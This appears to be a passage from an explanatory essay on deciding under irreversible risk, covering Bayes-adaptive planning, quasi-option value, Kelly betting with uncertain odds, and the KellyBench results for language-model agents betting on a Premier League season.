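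*Contingency Planning with Latent World Models under Irreversible Outcomes* (Chowdhury, Sakib and colleagues, 2026) tests these ideas on simulated robots. The planner imagines several possible futures for each plan, whereas a standard one predicts a single average future. In one example, a direct path across thin ice takes 10 time steps, but half the time the agent falls through and is stuck until the episode ends at step 50. Crossing therefore takes 30 steps on average, while a detour takes 20. A longer episode makes the detour more attractive, even though the agent learns nothing from taking it. If the episode ended at step 25, crossing would average 17.5 steps and be the better choice. Like the inspection, the detour involves a one-time loss and still lets the agent reach the full reward, whereas refusing the lever outright loses half a point on every step.

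In another example, one of two doors is locked, and a switch shows which. Guessing takes 14 steps on average, while checking the switch first takes 12. When the planner had a perfect simulator, letting it adapt its later moves to what it would observe raised its success rate on such a task from 59% to 87%. On four tasks where the hazard came without warning, the same ability added only 1 to 4 percentage points, because the planner could observe nothing in time to avoid it.

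Caution lowered the success rate of Chowdhury and colleagues' planner on a task where a robot had to push a block past a pit. The planner tried to go around the pit but rarely completed the route, so it succeeded 13.5% of the time. A standard planner that did not account for the risk and pushed straight across succeeded 37.5% of the time.

How much any of this helps in practice depends on how often an agent can learn about real traps without triggering them. *Musings on Exploration* argues that most traps leave clues elsewhere, and that small tests in uninhabited areas can show what a full nuclear arsenal would do. A commenter objects with a speculative case from physics in which humanity could survive the heat death of the universe only through a controlled collapse of the vacuum, but the experiments needed to learn whether that is safe could set off an uncontrolled one. Everyday hazards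 seem closer to the nuclear example, but the commenter is right that no general argument guarantees a safe test.

### Waiting before an irreversible investment

Economists studied the same problem in decisions about developing wild land. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), Arrow and Fisher showed that the prospect of learning more is a reason to delay an irreversible step, even for someone with no aversion to risk. Claude Henry also showed this in 1974.

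*Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) sets out the model in two periods. A landowner can develop a tract now, develop it later or leave it alone. Development is permanent, and the owner learns what each choice is worth at the start of the second period. For illustration, let development bring 1 in the first period and 4 in the second. Preservation brings nothing in the first period, and in the second it brings 10 with probability 30% and otherwise nothing.

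Developing at once is worth 5. If the owner replaces the uncertain benefit of preservation with its average, 3, waiting appears to be worth only 4, so the owner develops. Taking the coming information into account raises the expected value of waiting to 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 4 = 5.8, so the owner waits. Fisher says that generations of cost-benefit analysts, including himself, have used the average.

Arrow and Fisher called the difference between 5.8 and 4 the quasi-option value. It is the average payoff from making the best choice in each possible case, minus the payoff from the single choice that is best on average, and it is never negative. *Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets* (2026) includes a general proof that a Bayesian agent never expects to lose by receiving free information. For the lever, this difference is 0.95 − 0.9 = 0.05 per step.

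Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck developed a similar measure for business investment, the value of the option to postpone. Fisher treats it as equivalent to quasi-option value, but Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, distinguishes them. Quasi-option value is the value of learning to an owner who waits, here 1.8. Dixit and Pindyck's measure is the net gain from waiting, here 5.8 − 5 = 0.8, and it determines whether the owner should wait. Bernanke (1980), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, had already stated the rule for investors, who should go ahead only when deferring costs more than the resulting information is expected to be worth.

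The OECD's guidance on cost-benefit analysis lists uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn as the conditions for quasi-option value. The agent must be able to learn while it waits. If it can find out what the lever does only by pulling it, waiting gains nothing. Uncertainty also has to be substantial. In the numerical experiments of *An Irreversible Investment Problem with Incomplete Information about Profitability* (2025), information about whether a project is profitable is worth most to an investor with intermediate beliefs. Likewise, learning whether the lever is a trap is worth most when the agent puts the probability of a trap at one half, and almost nothing when it is nearly certain either way.

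The main exception is when waiting may also be irreversible. Ha-Duong and Morel (2003), in *The real option with absorbing barrier*, analyse an investor who may lose the opportunity by delaying, and find that this risk makes earlier investment optimal. If the lever had a 5% chance of disappearing on each step of the inspection, the longest inspection worth making at a discount factor of 0.99 would drop from 11 steps to 1. At 0.999 it would still be only 2, so greater patience would no longer make the agent much more cautious.

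Other exceptions arise when the choice is how much to commit, not whether to. Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, argue that these are rarer than earlier economists thought, and accept two. One requires an oddly shaped benefit function. The other concerns people who will soon learn what return their savings earn. Saving more today keeps more options open, but people who strongly dislike uneven consumption save less when they expect to learn the return, because knowing it will help them divide their later spending better. This exception does not apply to an agent that simply adds up discounted reward, because it has no such dislike.

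### Planning with sampled environments

The lever problem is easy to solve because there are only two possible environments and one pull reveals which is real. Most BAMDPs are intractable to solve exactly. According to Guez, Silver and Dayan, this is because the set of possible beliefs is continuous or unbounded, and because predicting a single step requires averaging over every environment the agent still considers possible. If each of four actions can have three outcomes, there are 12^10, or about 62 billion, possible ten-step histories. *Local Bandit Approximation for Optimal Learning Problems* (Duff and Barto, 1996) proposed treating parts of the problem as bandits so that an agent could still use Gittins indices.

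Most later methods rely on sampling. *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning using Sample-Based Search* (Guez, Silver and Dayan, 2012) introduced the best-known of these, Bayes-Adaptive Monte-Carlo Planning (BAMCP). Before each real action, the planner runs many simulations and builds a tree of possible histories from them. Each simulation takes place in a single environment drawn from the agent's current beliefs. The planner favours actions that have done well in earlier simulations but gives some preference to those it has rarely tried. When it reaches a history it has not simulated before, it finishes the run with a simple default policy, then updates the average result for each action along the way. After the last simulation, the agent takes the available action with the highest average.

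The planner is fast because it never applies Bayes' rule inside the tree. If 1,000 simulations pull the lever, about 900 will be in environments where it is good and 100 in environments where it is a trap. All the simulations that reach the history "pulled the lever and received 1" come from the first group, so the mix of environments in those simulations already matches what the agent would believe after that history.

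With unlimited simulations, BAMCP converges to the Bayes-optimal policy. In tests against Gittins indices on bandit problems, it converged slowly only where the options were almost equally good, so mistakes lost little reward. In a maze with 264 states, it collected 965 points in 20,000 steps, while the best of the rival planners run in the same study collected 671.

Any such method handles rare disasters poorly. Suppose a lever has a one in 10,000 chance of being a trap, and the trap takes away 10,000 points on every step. The lever's average reward is then slightly below zero, so the agent should not pull it. But a planner that draws 1,000 environments has about a 90% chance of drawing none with a trap, in which case it will pull the lever. The guarantee of convergence does not help an agent that has to act after 1,000 simulations.

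Thompson sampling takes less computation than Bayes-optimal planning because it plans for one sampled environment at a time, but it handles traps much worse. It never inspects the lever, because within a single sampled environment there is nothing left to find out. If the probability of a trap is 60%, a Bayes-optimal agent never pulls the lever without inspecting it first. Thompson sampling pulls it with probability 40% on every step, so the chance that it pulls within five steps is 92%. A commenter on *Musings on Exploration* explains that designers accept such methods because the Bayes-optimal policy is harder to compute.

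Guez, Silver and Dayan compared BAMCP with Thompson sampling on a real dataset of 8,124 mushrooms. Eating an edible mushroom earned 5 points, eating a poisonous one lost 15, and ignoring one earned nothing. Only 51.8% were edible, so eating a random mushroom would lose 4.6 points on average. Starting without any labelled examples, the BAMCP agent still finished 150 steps with a positive score, and Thompson sampling with the same statistical model did worse. This is good evidence that planning over future beliefs restrains an agent when mistakes carry large penalties, but the task did not test fatal actions, because an agent that ate a poisonous mushroom carried on to the next one.

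*Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) extends BAMCP to tasks defined by rules about what must or must not happen over time. If a simulated run breaks a rule in a way that no later action can fix, the planner stops the run and gives it a value of zero. *Beyond Markovian* (2025) applies the Bayes-adaptive objective to language models, so that a model learns to switch strategies partway through a problem when its first attempt goes badly.

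### What Bayes-optimality promises

Even with perfect planning, one in ten Bayes-optimal agents can end up in the trap, because each agent judges the expected reward to be worth that risk.

The guarantee is only as reliable as the prior. If 60% of such levers are traps, an agent that believes the figure is 10% will pull and earn 40 points on average, less than the 50 it gave up, and it won't discover its mistake until it hits a trap. Overconfidence also stops the agent from inspecting the lever first. An agent with a discount factor of 0.99 that puts the chance of a trap at 0.1% will refuse even a one-step inspection, which would be worth about 4.6 points if the real chance were 10%. Overestimating the risk is safer, but the error persists, as it does when an agent underrates a bandit arm. Without an inspection, an agent that puts the chance of a trap at 60% when it is really 10% never pulls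 and forgoes 40 points on average. The case on universal learning agents shows how much the choice of prior can change behaviour.

The reward assigned to the trap matters just as much. The lever example sets it to zero, which treats ruin as no worse than earning nothing. With a 10% probability of a trap, pulling the lever stops being worthwhile once that reward falls below −4 per step. If the people affected would set it at −10, they would want the agent to leave the lever alone, but an agent whose reward function sets it to zero will still pull the lever.

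Even with the right prior and the right score for the trap, an agent that maximises expected reward can accept one gamble after another. Suppose that each time it survives, it finds another lever that doubles its pay with probability 0.9 and is fatal with probability 0.1. Each pull multiplies its expected pay by 1.8, so it pulls every lever it finds. About 35% of such agents survive ten levers, and about one in 200 survive fifty. The survivors earn enough to keep the average rising, as in the coin game. The Kelly bettor avoids this by maximising the expected logarithm of wealth, which makes ruin infinitely bad.

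## The Kelly bettor who has to estimate the odds

Some agents can choose how much to risk, which the lever did not allow. In 1956 John Kelly, a researcher at Bell Labs, worked out what share of their wealth a gambler should stake on each of a long series of favourable bets. This share, the Kelly fraction, maximises the expected growth of the logarithm of wealth. Since the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, a Kelly bettor never stakes everything on a bet that could lose. Thorp (1997), in *The Kelly Criterion in Blackjack, Sports Betting, and the Stock Market*, calls finding favourable bets the gambler's central problem, but adds that the gambler must also know how much to bet.

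### The stake when the odds are known

Suppose a bet pays b for each unit staked with probability p, and otherwise loses the stake. Staking a share f of wealth multiplies it by 1 + bf after a win and by 1 − f after a loss. The expected log growth per bet is therefore

g(f) = p · ln(1 + bf) + (1 − p) · ln(1 − f)

This is highest where pb/(1 + bf) = (1 − p)/(1 − f), which gives the Kelly fraction:

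f* = (bp − (1 − p))/b

The numerator is the expected profit per unit staked, called the edge. The bettor should stake the edge divided by the odds, or nothing if the edge is negative. At even odds, b is 1 and the formula reduces to 2p − 1, so a bettor with a 0.6 chance of winning should stake 20% of the bankroll.

| Share staked at even odds | Growth of average wealth per bet, p = 0.6 | Log growth per bet, p = 0.6 | Log growth per bet, p = 0.55 |
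|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2% | 0.0150 | 0.0050 |
| 20% | 4% | 0.0201 | −0.0001 |
| 40% | 8% | −0.0024 | −0.0448 |
| 100% | 20% | minus infinity | minus infinity |

Staking everything on each bet maximizes average wealth, which grows 6.2-fold over ten bets, but only 0.6% of bettors still have any money by then. At the Kelly stake, typical wealth doubles about every 34 bets. Betting half the Kelly stake gives three quarters of that growth rate.

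The last column shows what happens to a bettor who believes that p is 0.6 when it is really 0.55. The bet is still favourable, but a 20% stake earns roughly nothing, while the correct stake of 10% would have earned 0.005 per bet. Near even odds, staking f instead of f* loses about (f − f*)²/2 in growth, so doubling the error quadruples the loss. *Gambling under unknown probabilities as a proxy for real world decisions* (Aldous and Bruss, 2020) finds the same pattern in several other models of betting and calls it the error-squared principle. The paper excludes unlikely events with large consequences, for which squared error is the wrong measure.

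Overestimating and underestimating the odds reduce growth by about the same amount. A bettor who mistakes 0.6 for 0.55 also loses 0.005 of growth per bet, but keeps 0.015 and has smaller swings.

### Betting on a posterior

Browne and Whitt (1996), in *Portfolio choice and the Bayesian Kelly criterion*, derive optimal policies for a bettor who cannot observe the parameters of the process they are betting on. A bettor with logarithmic utility puts the posterior mean of the win probability p into Kelly's formula.

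This works because g(f) is linear in p, so averaging it over the bettor's beliefs simply replaces p with its mean. The logarithm of final wealth is also a sum with one term for each bet, and each stake affects only its own term. The bettor can therefore treat every bet as if it were the last, without searching through possible futures as the Bayes-adaptive planner must. The argument holds if the results are independent once p is fixed, the bettor may stake any share of wealth, and the bettor sees the result of every round whatever the stake.

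The spread of the posterior doesn't affect the next stake. Someone who is sure that p is 0.6 stakes 20%, and so does someone who thinks it equally likely to be 0.4 or 0.8. The first bettor still stakes 20% after a win or a loss, while the second stakes a third after a win and nothing after a loss.

The prior determines how soon the bettor makes large bets. A Beta(*a*, *a*) prior works like a record of earlier bets with *a* wins and *a* losses. After a single win at even odds, the posterior mean is (*a* + 1)/(2*a* + 1), and the bettor stakes 1/(2*a* + 1) of their wealth. With a uniform prior (*a* = 1), the mean is 2/3 and the stake is a third of their wealth, compared with about 1% for a Beta(50, 50) prior.

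Both bettors in the table start with wealth of 1 and bet on 100 tosses of a coin of unknown bias. They can back either side at even odds. Each toss multiplies a bettor's wealth by twice the probability they had given to the side that came up, and the order of the tosses doesn't affect their final wealth.

| Heads in 100 tosses | Uniform prior | Beta(50, 50) prior | Kelly stake for the actual frequency |
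|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.12 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| 60 | 0.91 | 1.93 | 7.49 |
| 70 | 427 | 40 | 3,745 |

On a coin that comes up heads half the time, the bettor with the uniform prior loses 88% of their wealth by mistaking short runs for bias. Most of the loss happens early. If five of the first ten tosses are heads, this bettor has already lost 63%, against 5% for the bettor with the Beta(50, 50) prior. Even with 60 heads, the bettor with the uniform prior loses money, though anyone who knew the coin's bias could have profited. The uniform prior does better only when the bias is large. It treats a coin that lands heads 90% of the time as no less plausible than a fair one, even though it may look like an admission of ignorance, so the bettor stakes heavily after a short run.

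These losses have a limit. *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors* (Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock, 2012) shows that betting moves wealth among Kelly bettors with different fixed beliefs exactly as Bayes' rule moves probability among hypotheses. A single Bayesian bettor is in effect a fund that divides its money among such bettors in proportion to its prior. If it assigns the correct value of p a prior probability of 1%, it will have at least 1% of the wealth of someone who knew p from the start, however long the betting continues. An agent that pulls the lever and finds a trap has no such limit on its losses.

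### When the bettor has to bet to learn

The Kelly bettor in these examples has no reason to explore. The coin lands the same way whether the bettor has staked a third of their wealth or nothing, so they can learn from a round without betting on it. An observer who watched 100 tosses before betting would learn exactly as much from them as the bettor with the uniform prior, and would keep all their money if the coin were fair.

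Many real bets reveal their results only to those who take part. A lender finds out whether a new kind of borrower repays only by making some loans. Suppose a machine pays even odds with an unknown probability of winning. The bettor can't bet against it and sees the result only after staking at least 1% of their wealth. With a uniform prior, the Kelly stake is zero, so a bettor who follows the formula never learns anything about the machine. A 1% stake lowers expected log growth by 0.00005. It wins half the time, and the bettor can then stake a third of their wealth on the next round, for an expected log growth of 0.057. The trial therefore adds about 0.028 to expected log growth on the next round alone, more than 500 times the initial loss in expected log growth.

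The bettor loses little by exploring here because a small stake on an apparently fair bet reduces expected log wealth in proportion to the square of the stake, while any stake above the minimum gives the same information. After some losses, the bet looks unfavourable and the reduction becomes directly proportional to the stake. The bettor then faces the bandit problem again and may abandon a good machine after a run of bad luck.

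A Kelly bettor who could learn only by staking everything would refuse. Unlike the Bayes-adaptive agent, they would reject the untested lever if a trap meant zero wealth and had any probability above zero, even one in a billion, however large the prize. Taken literally, this rule is too strict to use, because if every available action, including doing nothing, carries some tiny chance of total loss, they all score minus infinity and the rule can't rank them. The protection also disappears if the prior gives a real danger a probability of zero, since the bettor will then stake everything.

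### Why experienced bettors stake less

Professional gamblers commonly use fractional Kelly, staking a fixed fraction of the Kelly amount, often half. *Optimal sports betting strategies in practice* (Uhrín, Šourek and colleagues, 2021) shows why with an example. A coin lands tails 40% of the time. The bookmaker estimates 35% and, after taking a margin, offers a payout of 2.71 for each unit staked on tails. The bettor estimates 45%. The bettor is right that tails is a good bet, but expects a profit of 22% on each unit staked when the true expected profit is 8.4%.

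Using Kelly's formula, this bettor stakes about 13% of their wealth, when the correct stake is about 5%. They lose about 0.003 in log growth per bet, even though they correctly identified the bet as favourable. Half the 13% stake would gain 0.0019, close to the maximum of 0.0020.

Choosing which bets to take also introduces a bias. A bettor stakes money when their estimate of the probability is above the one implied by the price, which is more likely to happen when the estimate is too high. Even a forecaster whose errors average out to zero will therefore overestimate, on average, the edge on the bets they make.

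A rough formula shows how much to cut the stake. Suppose the estimate of p is right on average but typically off by σ (its root-mean-square error), and the bettor can back either side at even odds. The fraction of the estimated Kelly stake that maximises growth is then approximately

(p − ½)² / ((p − ½)² + σ²)

If p is 0.55 and σ is 0.05, the best stake is half the Kelly bet. This fraction shrinks as the error in the estimate grows relative to the edge.

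The formula applies to a raw estimate. A posterior mean already includes the correction, so the formula is consistent with the result that only the posterior mean matters. Beygelzimer and colleagues show that staking a fraction λ of the Kelly amount is the same as staking the full amount on a revised belief, λp + (1 − λ)m, where m is the probability implied by the market price. If the bettor's own estimate uses t observations and the bettor thinks the market's uses t′, Bayes' rule gives λ = t/(t + t′).

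Half Kelly is therefore right for a bettor who thinks they know as much as the market does. The Beta(50, 50) prior treats an even-money price as worth 100 observations, so a bettor with this prior acts on 1% of the observed edge after one toss, half of it after 100 and 90% after 900. A bettor who always stakes the same fraction of Kelly bets too much at first and too little later.

Uhrín and colleagues tested betting strategies on horse racing, basketball and football, and concluded that the formal rules need additional risk control in practice. An adaptive version of fractional Kelly did well across a wide range of settings. They also found that a worse forecasting model with a better staking strategy can easily beat a better model with a worse one. (The next case covers KellyBench, which tests language models on both skills.)

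Errors about the size of wins and losses do similar damage. Lillo, Mazzarisi and Tsaknaki (2025), in *Tackling estimation risk in Kelly investing using options*, consider a stock that is equally likely to rise by half or fall by a third, alongside a bond that pays 5%. The best share of wealth to hold in the stock is about 20%. An investor who thinks the stock will either triple or lose two thirds of its value holds 46%, and their wealth grows more slowly than if they held only the bond. Lillo and colleagues propose combining two portfolios, one of which includes options on the stock, so that the errors in the two portfolios offset each other. They prove that this works in a simple two-outcome market, but describe estimation risk in general as an open issue.

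### The chance of deep losses

Full Kelly betting involves large losses along the way, even with correct odds. If the bets are small and frequent, log wealth behaves approximately like a random walk in continuous time. A bettor who stakes k times the Kelly amount then gets a share 2k − k² of the maximum growth. The probability that their wealth ever falls to a fraction x of its starting value is x^(2/k − 1).

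| Multiple of the Kelly stake | Share of maximum growth | Chance of ever losing half |
|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 44% | 0.8% |
| 1/2 | 75% | 12.5% |
| 1 | 100% | 50% |
| 2 | none | certain |

Ziemba (2016), in *A response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's objections to Kelly capital growth*, reports a simulation in which bettors who knew the exact odds started with 1,000 and made 700 bets, each with an expected profit of 14%. Over 1,000 runs, the median full Kelly bettor finished with 17,269 and the median half Kelly bettor with 8,043. But 13% of the full Kelly bettors failed to finish ahead, compared with 4.6% of the half Kelly bettors, and the unluckiest fell to 18 and 145 respectively.

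A designer can limit such losses directly by capping the probability that wealth ever falls below a chosen level α. Busseti, Ryu and Boyd (2016), in *Risk-Constrained Kelly Gambling*, maximise log growth subject to this cap. The probability is hard to calculate, so they use a stricter condition that is easy to check. The average of R^(−λ) must be at most 1, where R is the factor by which one round of betting multiplies wealth. If this condition holds, the chance of wealth ever falling below α is less than α^λ.

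To see why, suppose wealth W starts at 1. Then W^(−λ) also starts at 1, and under the condition it never grows on average. If wealth fell below α, W^(−λ) would exceed α^(−λ), and a positive quantity that starts at 1 and never grows on average has probability at most α^λ of ever doing so. For the even-money bet with p = 0.6, the full Kelly stake meets the condition with λ = 1, because 0.6/1.2 + 0.4/0.8 = 1. The chance of wealth ever falling below half is therefore less than one half, and this result doesn't rely on a continuous approximation.

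Suppose the designer wants less than a 10% chance of ever losing more than 30%. This requires λ = 6.46, which cuts the stake on the same bet from 20% to about 5.4% and log growth from 0.020 to about 0.009. For a single repeated bet of this kind, the constrained solution is just a fraction of the Kelly stake.

The method helps more when there are many bets, because it can change how the money is divided among them as well as the total amount bet. Busseti and colleagues simulated 100 rounds with 19 risky bets available. Full Kelly had a growth rate of 0.062, but 40% of runs lost more than 30% at some point. The constrained bettor reduced that share to 10%, partly by spreading money away from one large bet, and had a growth rate of 0.047. Fractional Kelly with the same risk had a growth rate of about 0.035. In a second experiment, resembling an ordinary investment portfolio, the two methods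 performed essentially the same.

The guarantee depends on how accurate the estimated odds are. If p is actually 0.55 and the bettor still stakes 5.4%, the chance of eventually losing more than 30% rises from below 10% to above 30%. A drawdown limit still reduces the damage from a wrong estimate because it makes the stakes smaller.

### Fifteen seasons at Tokyo Racecourse

*Kelly betting on horse races with uncertainty in probability estimates* (Metel, 2017) builds the uncertainty into the choice of stakes. The study used 6,000 races at Tokyo Racecourse from 2002 to 2016, split at random into five sets of 1,200. A statistical model estimated each horse's chance of winning from its record, its connections and the final odds. Each strategy started with 500, and the results are averages over the five sets.

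| Strategy | Final wealth | Races bet on | Average bet per race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Kelly | 1,039 | 493 | 12.60 |
| Kelly with mean probabilities | 1,044 | 502 | 12.90 |
| Half Kelly | 743 | 493 | 5.39 |
| Robust, 90% confidence | 1,087 | 294 | 18.46 |
| Robust, 99% confidence | 1,244 | 250 | 21.08 |

The robust bettor chooses the stakes with the highest log growth it can count on at the stated confidence level, given the uncertainty in the model's estimates. At 99%, it bet on about half as many races as standard Kelly but staked more on each, and wagered 15% less in total. Half Kelly halves every stake, even on the best-supported bets, while the robust method mostly drops the doubtful bets. Kelly with mean probabilities, which averages over the uncertainty as Browne and Whitt's rule does, made almost no difference because the average probabilities differed from the original estimates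 by only about 0.001.

These results probably make large stakes look better than they are. Metel calibrated the model on each set and then simulated the betting, apparently on the same races, so the estimates were more accurate than a bettor's would have been before the race. That favours standard Kelly over half Kelly, which is meant to guard against the errors that this design reduces. The simulation also assumes that the bettor sees the final odds before betting and that the bets don't change them. The more useful finding is that the robust method improved on standard Kelly by betting selectively, though only a test on later races would show how much of the gain was real.

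### The dispute over logarithmic utility

The economist Paul Samuelson objected for decades to the idea that anyone with a long horizon should maximise the expected logarithm of wealth. In *Why We Should Not Make Mean Log of Wealth Big* (1979), he accepts that a Kelly bettor will almost certainly end up richer than someone who follows their own taste for risk, but argues that finishing ahead nearly every time does not guarantee higher expected utility.

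In the earlier even-money bet with p = 0.6, someone whose utility is the square root of wealth should stake 38% of their wealth each time, and someone whose utility is −1/wealth should stake 10%, close to half Kelly. These stakes are the same whether there is one bet to come or a million. After 1,000 bets, the typical Kelly bettor's wealth has multiplied by about 560 million and the typical square-root bettor's by only about three. Yet when utility is the square root of wealth, the square-root bettor's strategy has about 100 times the expected utility of the Kelly strategy. Other utility functions don't make the best stake a fixed share of wealth. Under constant absolute risk aversion (CARA), discussed for AI systems in a later case, wealth has no effect on which gambles the agent accepts.

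Eden, Samuelson and Steiner (2026) explain this difference in *The Importance of Unlikely Events*. Over a long horizon, an investor with a utility function from this family behaves like a Kelly bettor with distorted odds. The square-root bettor stakes as if the chance of winning were 69%, and the more cautious one as if it were 55%. The chance of winning at least 69% of 1,000 bets is about one in a billion, but such runs would bring so much wealth that they determine the square-root bettor's choice. Unusually bad runs determine the choices of investors who are more cautious than one with logarithmic utility, who is the only one to plan for the typical run.

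Ziemba accepts Samuelson's objections as theoretically correct but defends the Kelly rule as a practical method, preferably with reduced stakes. He quotes the economist Harry Markowitz, who pointed out that the portfolio with the higher expected log growth will, with probability one, eventually move ahead and stay ahead forever. Markowitz thought it reasonable to call that portfolio better in the long run, but conceded that it might not be right for an investor with a finite life. The physicist Ole Peters goes further in *The time resolution of the St Petersburg paradox* (2011). He argues that the logarithm gives the growth rate one person experiences over time when gains and losses multiply, rather than expressing a preference. Expected wealth, by contrast, averages over many parallel outcomes, of which a person experiences only one.

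Peters's argument explains why the logarithm matters to a single bettor who reinvests everything, but it does not show that a bettor who cares about something else is making a mistake. For a designer, the practical case for the logarithm is stronger than the philosophical one, since few people would want an agent to risk most of its resources for a one-in-a-billion winning run. The case also depends on whose wealth is at stake. An owner who pools the winnings of a thousand independent bettors loses little when one fails, and can reasonably let each stake more than its own Kelly fraction. But if all thousand rely on the same mistaken estimate of the odds, they will overbet together, and pooling will not make up for the error.

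## Language-model agents that bet badly or settle too early

A current language model can write a correct program for the Kelly formula in seconds, but an agent built on one also has to estimate the odds, apply the formula to every bet and notice when its estimates are wrong. In a betting experiment from April 2026, agents failed at all three. Other 2026 experiments found agents that stopped exploring after very little evidence. This behavior is harder to judge, because optimal agents sometimes do the same.

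### A season of football betting

*KellyBench* (Grady, Parker and colleagues, 2026) simulates the 2023–24 English Premier League football season for agents to bet on. Each agent starts with £220 and goes through 120 matchdays in order. On each matchday it sees the matches and the bookmakers' odds, and can bet on a home win, a draw or an away win, or on whether a match will have more or fewer than 2.5 goals. It has match records from 1993 onwards, player statistics from 2008 onwards and a computer for building forecasting models, but no internet access. After each matchday it receives the results and new statistics, regardless of which bets it placed.

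The reward for each matchday is the logarithm of the bankroll afterwards divided by the bankroll before. Over a season, these rewards add up to the logarithm of the final bankroll divided by the initial bankroll, which is what a Kelly bettor maximises. The agent must place at least one bet per matchday, but the bet can be as small as a penny.

The table gives the results of 30 April 2026, with five runs per model. The last column shows how much worse the agents' forecasts were than the market's, measured by log loss on the bets the agents placed. Log loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, so lower is better.

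| Model | Average return | Best run | Worst run | Runs ruined | Log loss above the market's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −7.9% | +34.1% | −32.9% | 0 of 5 | 0.016 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −11.2% | +21.5% | −44.7% | 0 of 5 | 0.016 |
| GLM-5 | −51.6% | −14.3% | −100% | 1 of 5 | 0.054 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −66.0% | +33.7% | −100% | 3 of 5 | 0.068 |
| Kimi K2.5 | −89.6% | −77.7% | −100% | 2 of 5 | 0.080 |

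Only three of the 25 runs made a profit, and six lost everything. The results are worse by the benchmark's own reward than by average return, because one ruined run makes a model's average log reward minus infinity. An agent that bet a penny on every matchday would have risked £1.20 in total, or about 0.5% of its bankroll. Every model lost more than that on average. Much stronger models have come out since April, but nobody appears to have published KellyBench scores for them.

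### Where the money went

At fair odds, a full Kelly bet multiplies the bettor's wealth by the ratio of their probability for the actual outcome to the market's. The bettor's average log growth per bet is therefore the market's log loss minus their own. GPT-5.4's agents placed 115 bets on average, with a log loss 0.016 above the market's. At full Kelly stakes and fair odds, that gap would reduce log wealth by about 1.8, leaving 16% of the bankroll. The agents lost only 8% because they staked much less. Smaller stakes could limit losses, but to make a profit the agents needed to improve their forecasts, for instance by blending them with the market's.

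One Claude agent's opening match shows how bad the forecasts could be. Newly promoted Burnley were at home to Manchester City, the reigning champions. The odds implied a 12.5% chance of a Burnley win, but the agent's model put it at 40.1%. Full Kelly would have staked 32% of the bankroll on that estimate. The agent used quarter Kelly and staked £17, or 7.7%, the stake full Kelly would give for a 19% chance. It also placed two smaller bets on the match, bringing its total stake to £28, and lost all three. If the market's 12.5% was right, the Burnley bet lowered expected log wealth by 0.016, far less than the 0.19 drop from a full Kelly stake.

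Agents had trouble with promoted teams throughout. Luton had not played in the top division since 1992, so the league records contained nothing about them. In 22 of the 25 runs, the agent had no general way of handling such teams. One GLM-5 agent realised that its apparent edge on Luton came from missing data and stopped betting on them, but kept betting on the other two promoted clubs. More than once, Claude agents recognised that an edge was implausible but bet anyway, reasoning that they were supposed to follow their model. Another GLM-5 agent wrote three critiques of its own strategy and correctly identified the main errors, but fixed none of them.

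Many runs also lacked a sound staking rule. In nine, the agent sized its bets without the Kelly formula or any other principled method, and in seven it wrote code for Kelly stakes but never ran it. One Kimi agent had a correct quarter Kelly function, but a garbled command staked 98% of its bankroll on a single match and ruined the agent. A Gemini agent placed thirteen bets on one matchday, worth 38% of its bankroll, and never recovered. These agents knew about Kelly betting, so more instruction would probably not have helped. A betting tool that rejected bets once the day's total exceeded a fixed share of the bankroll would have blocked both mistakes.

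### Adaptive and static runs

Agents that kept adapting to new results lost 11.1% on average, partly adaptive ones lost 49.6%, and static ones, which fix their beliefs in August and bet on them until May, lost 70.0%. This is weaker evidence against committing early than the size of the gap suggests. GPT-5.4's agents adapted the most and Kimi K2.5's not at all, so the comparison is partly between a strong model and a weak one. An agent that goes bankrupt in autumn also has less time to adapt. Grady and colleagues are inconsistent about how common static runs were. They write that a majority of runs never updated their forecasting models, but their table of failures lists only seven.

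Comparisons between agents using the same model give mixed evidence on whether adapting helps. The one Gemini agent that retrained its model gained 33.7%, while the other four lost 91% on average. But the most profitable Claude agent never changed its strategy after the season began. The most elaborate GPT-5.4 agent switched between four betting rules according to their past returns and lost 32.9%. It had so few bets by which to judge each rule that it may largely have been responding to luck.

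Some agents adapted by giving up. One GPT-5.4 agent found that its forecasts were slightly worse than the market's and bet a penny on 60% of matchdays. This was sensible, and the agent could still check its forecasts against the results and return if they improved. Because agents see the results whether or not they bet, KellyBench tests whether they learn from evidence and stake sensibly on it, but not whether they will accept losses to get it.

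### How much one season can show

The bookmakers' margin makes it hard for anyone to profit. The implied probabilities for a match add up to about 105.3%, so a bettor who is exactly as accurate as the market loses about 5% of their stakes. Grady and colleagues also asked two people to build a strategy in a week. One, who had two years' experience with football models, gained 5.1% from 39 bets. That person's own probabilities implied a 38% chance of losing money on those bets, so the profit is weak evidence of an edge. The other, an AI researcher new to betting, lost 4.3%. A standard statistical model from 1997 lost 15.4%, which was better than three of the five language models.

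The ranking at the top is equally uncertain. Ars Technica's *AI models are terrible at betting on soccer* (2026) reported that the first version of the benchmark covered eight systems, with three runs each. Claude came first with a loss of about 11%, according to Webull's *AI Can Code, But It Can't Bet*. Grady and colleagues then dropped three systems and added two runs for each of the others, which put GPT-5.4 ahead. The difference between the two leaders is not statistically significant. All the runs use the same matches, so adding more can't correct for an unusual season. This season averaged 3.28 goals per match, compared with a historical average of 2.67.

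The models' training data also extends past the end of the season, so it may include the results. One GPT-5.4 agent recalled the correct score of the Burnley match in its reasoning but didn't use it because the rules required the agent to follow a statistical model. Recalling results should raise the agents' scores, so it can't explain their losses.

It is unclear whether better instructions would have helped. Giving Claude more than 30 research papers on football betting, with or without different agent software, did not improve its results. When Claude could read the rubric experts had written for grading strategies, its average loss over three runs fell to 0.7%. This suggests the agents were capable of a better strategy than the one they chose, although three runs are very few.

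### Choosing between two helpers

Even an optimal agent can settle on the worse option, so a language model that settles early has made a mistake only if a good agent would have done better on the same task.

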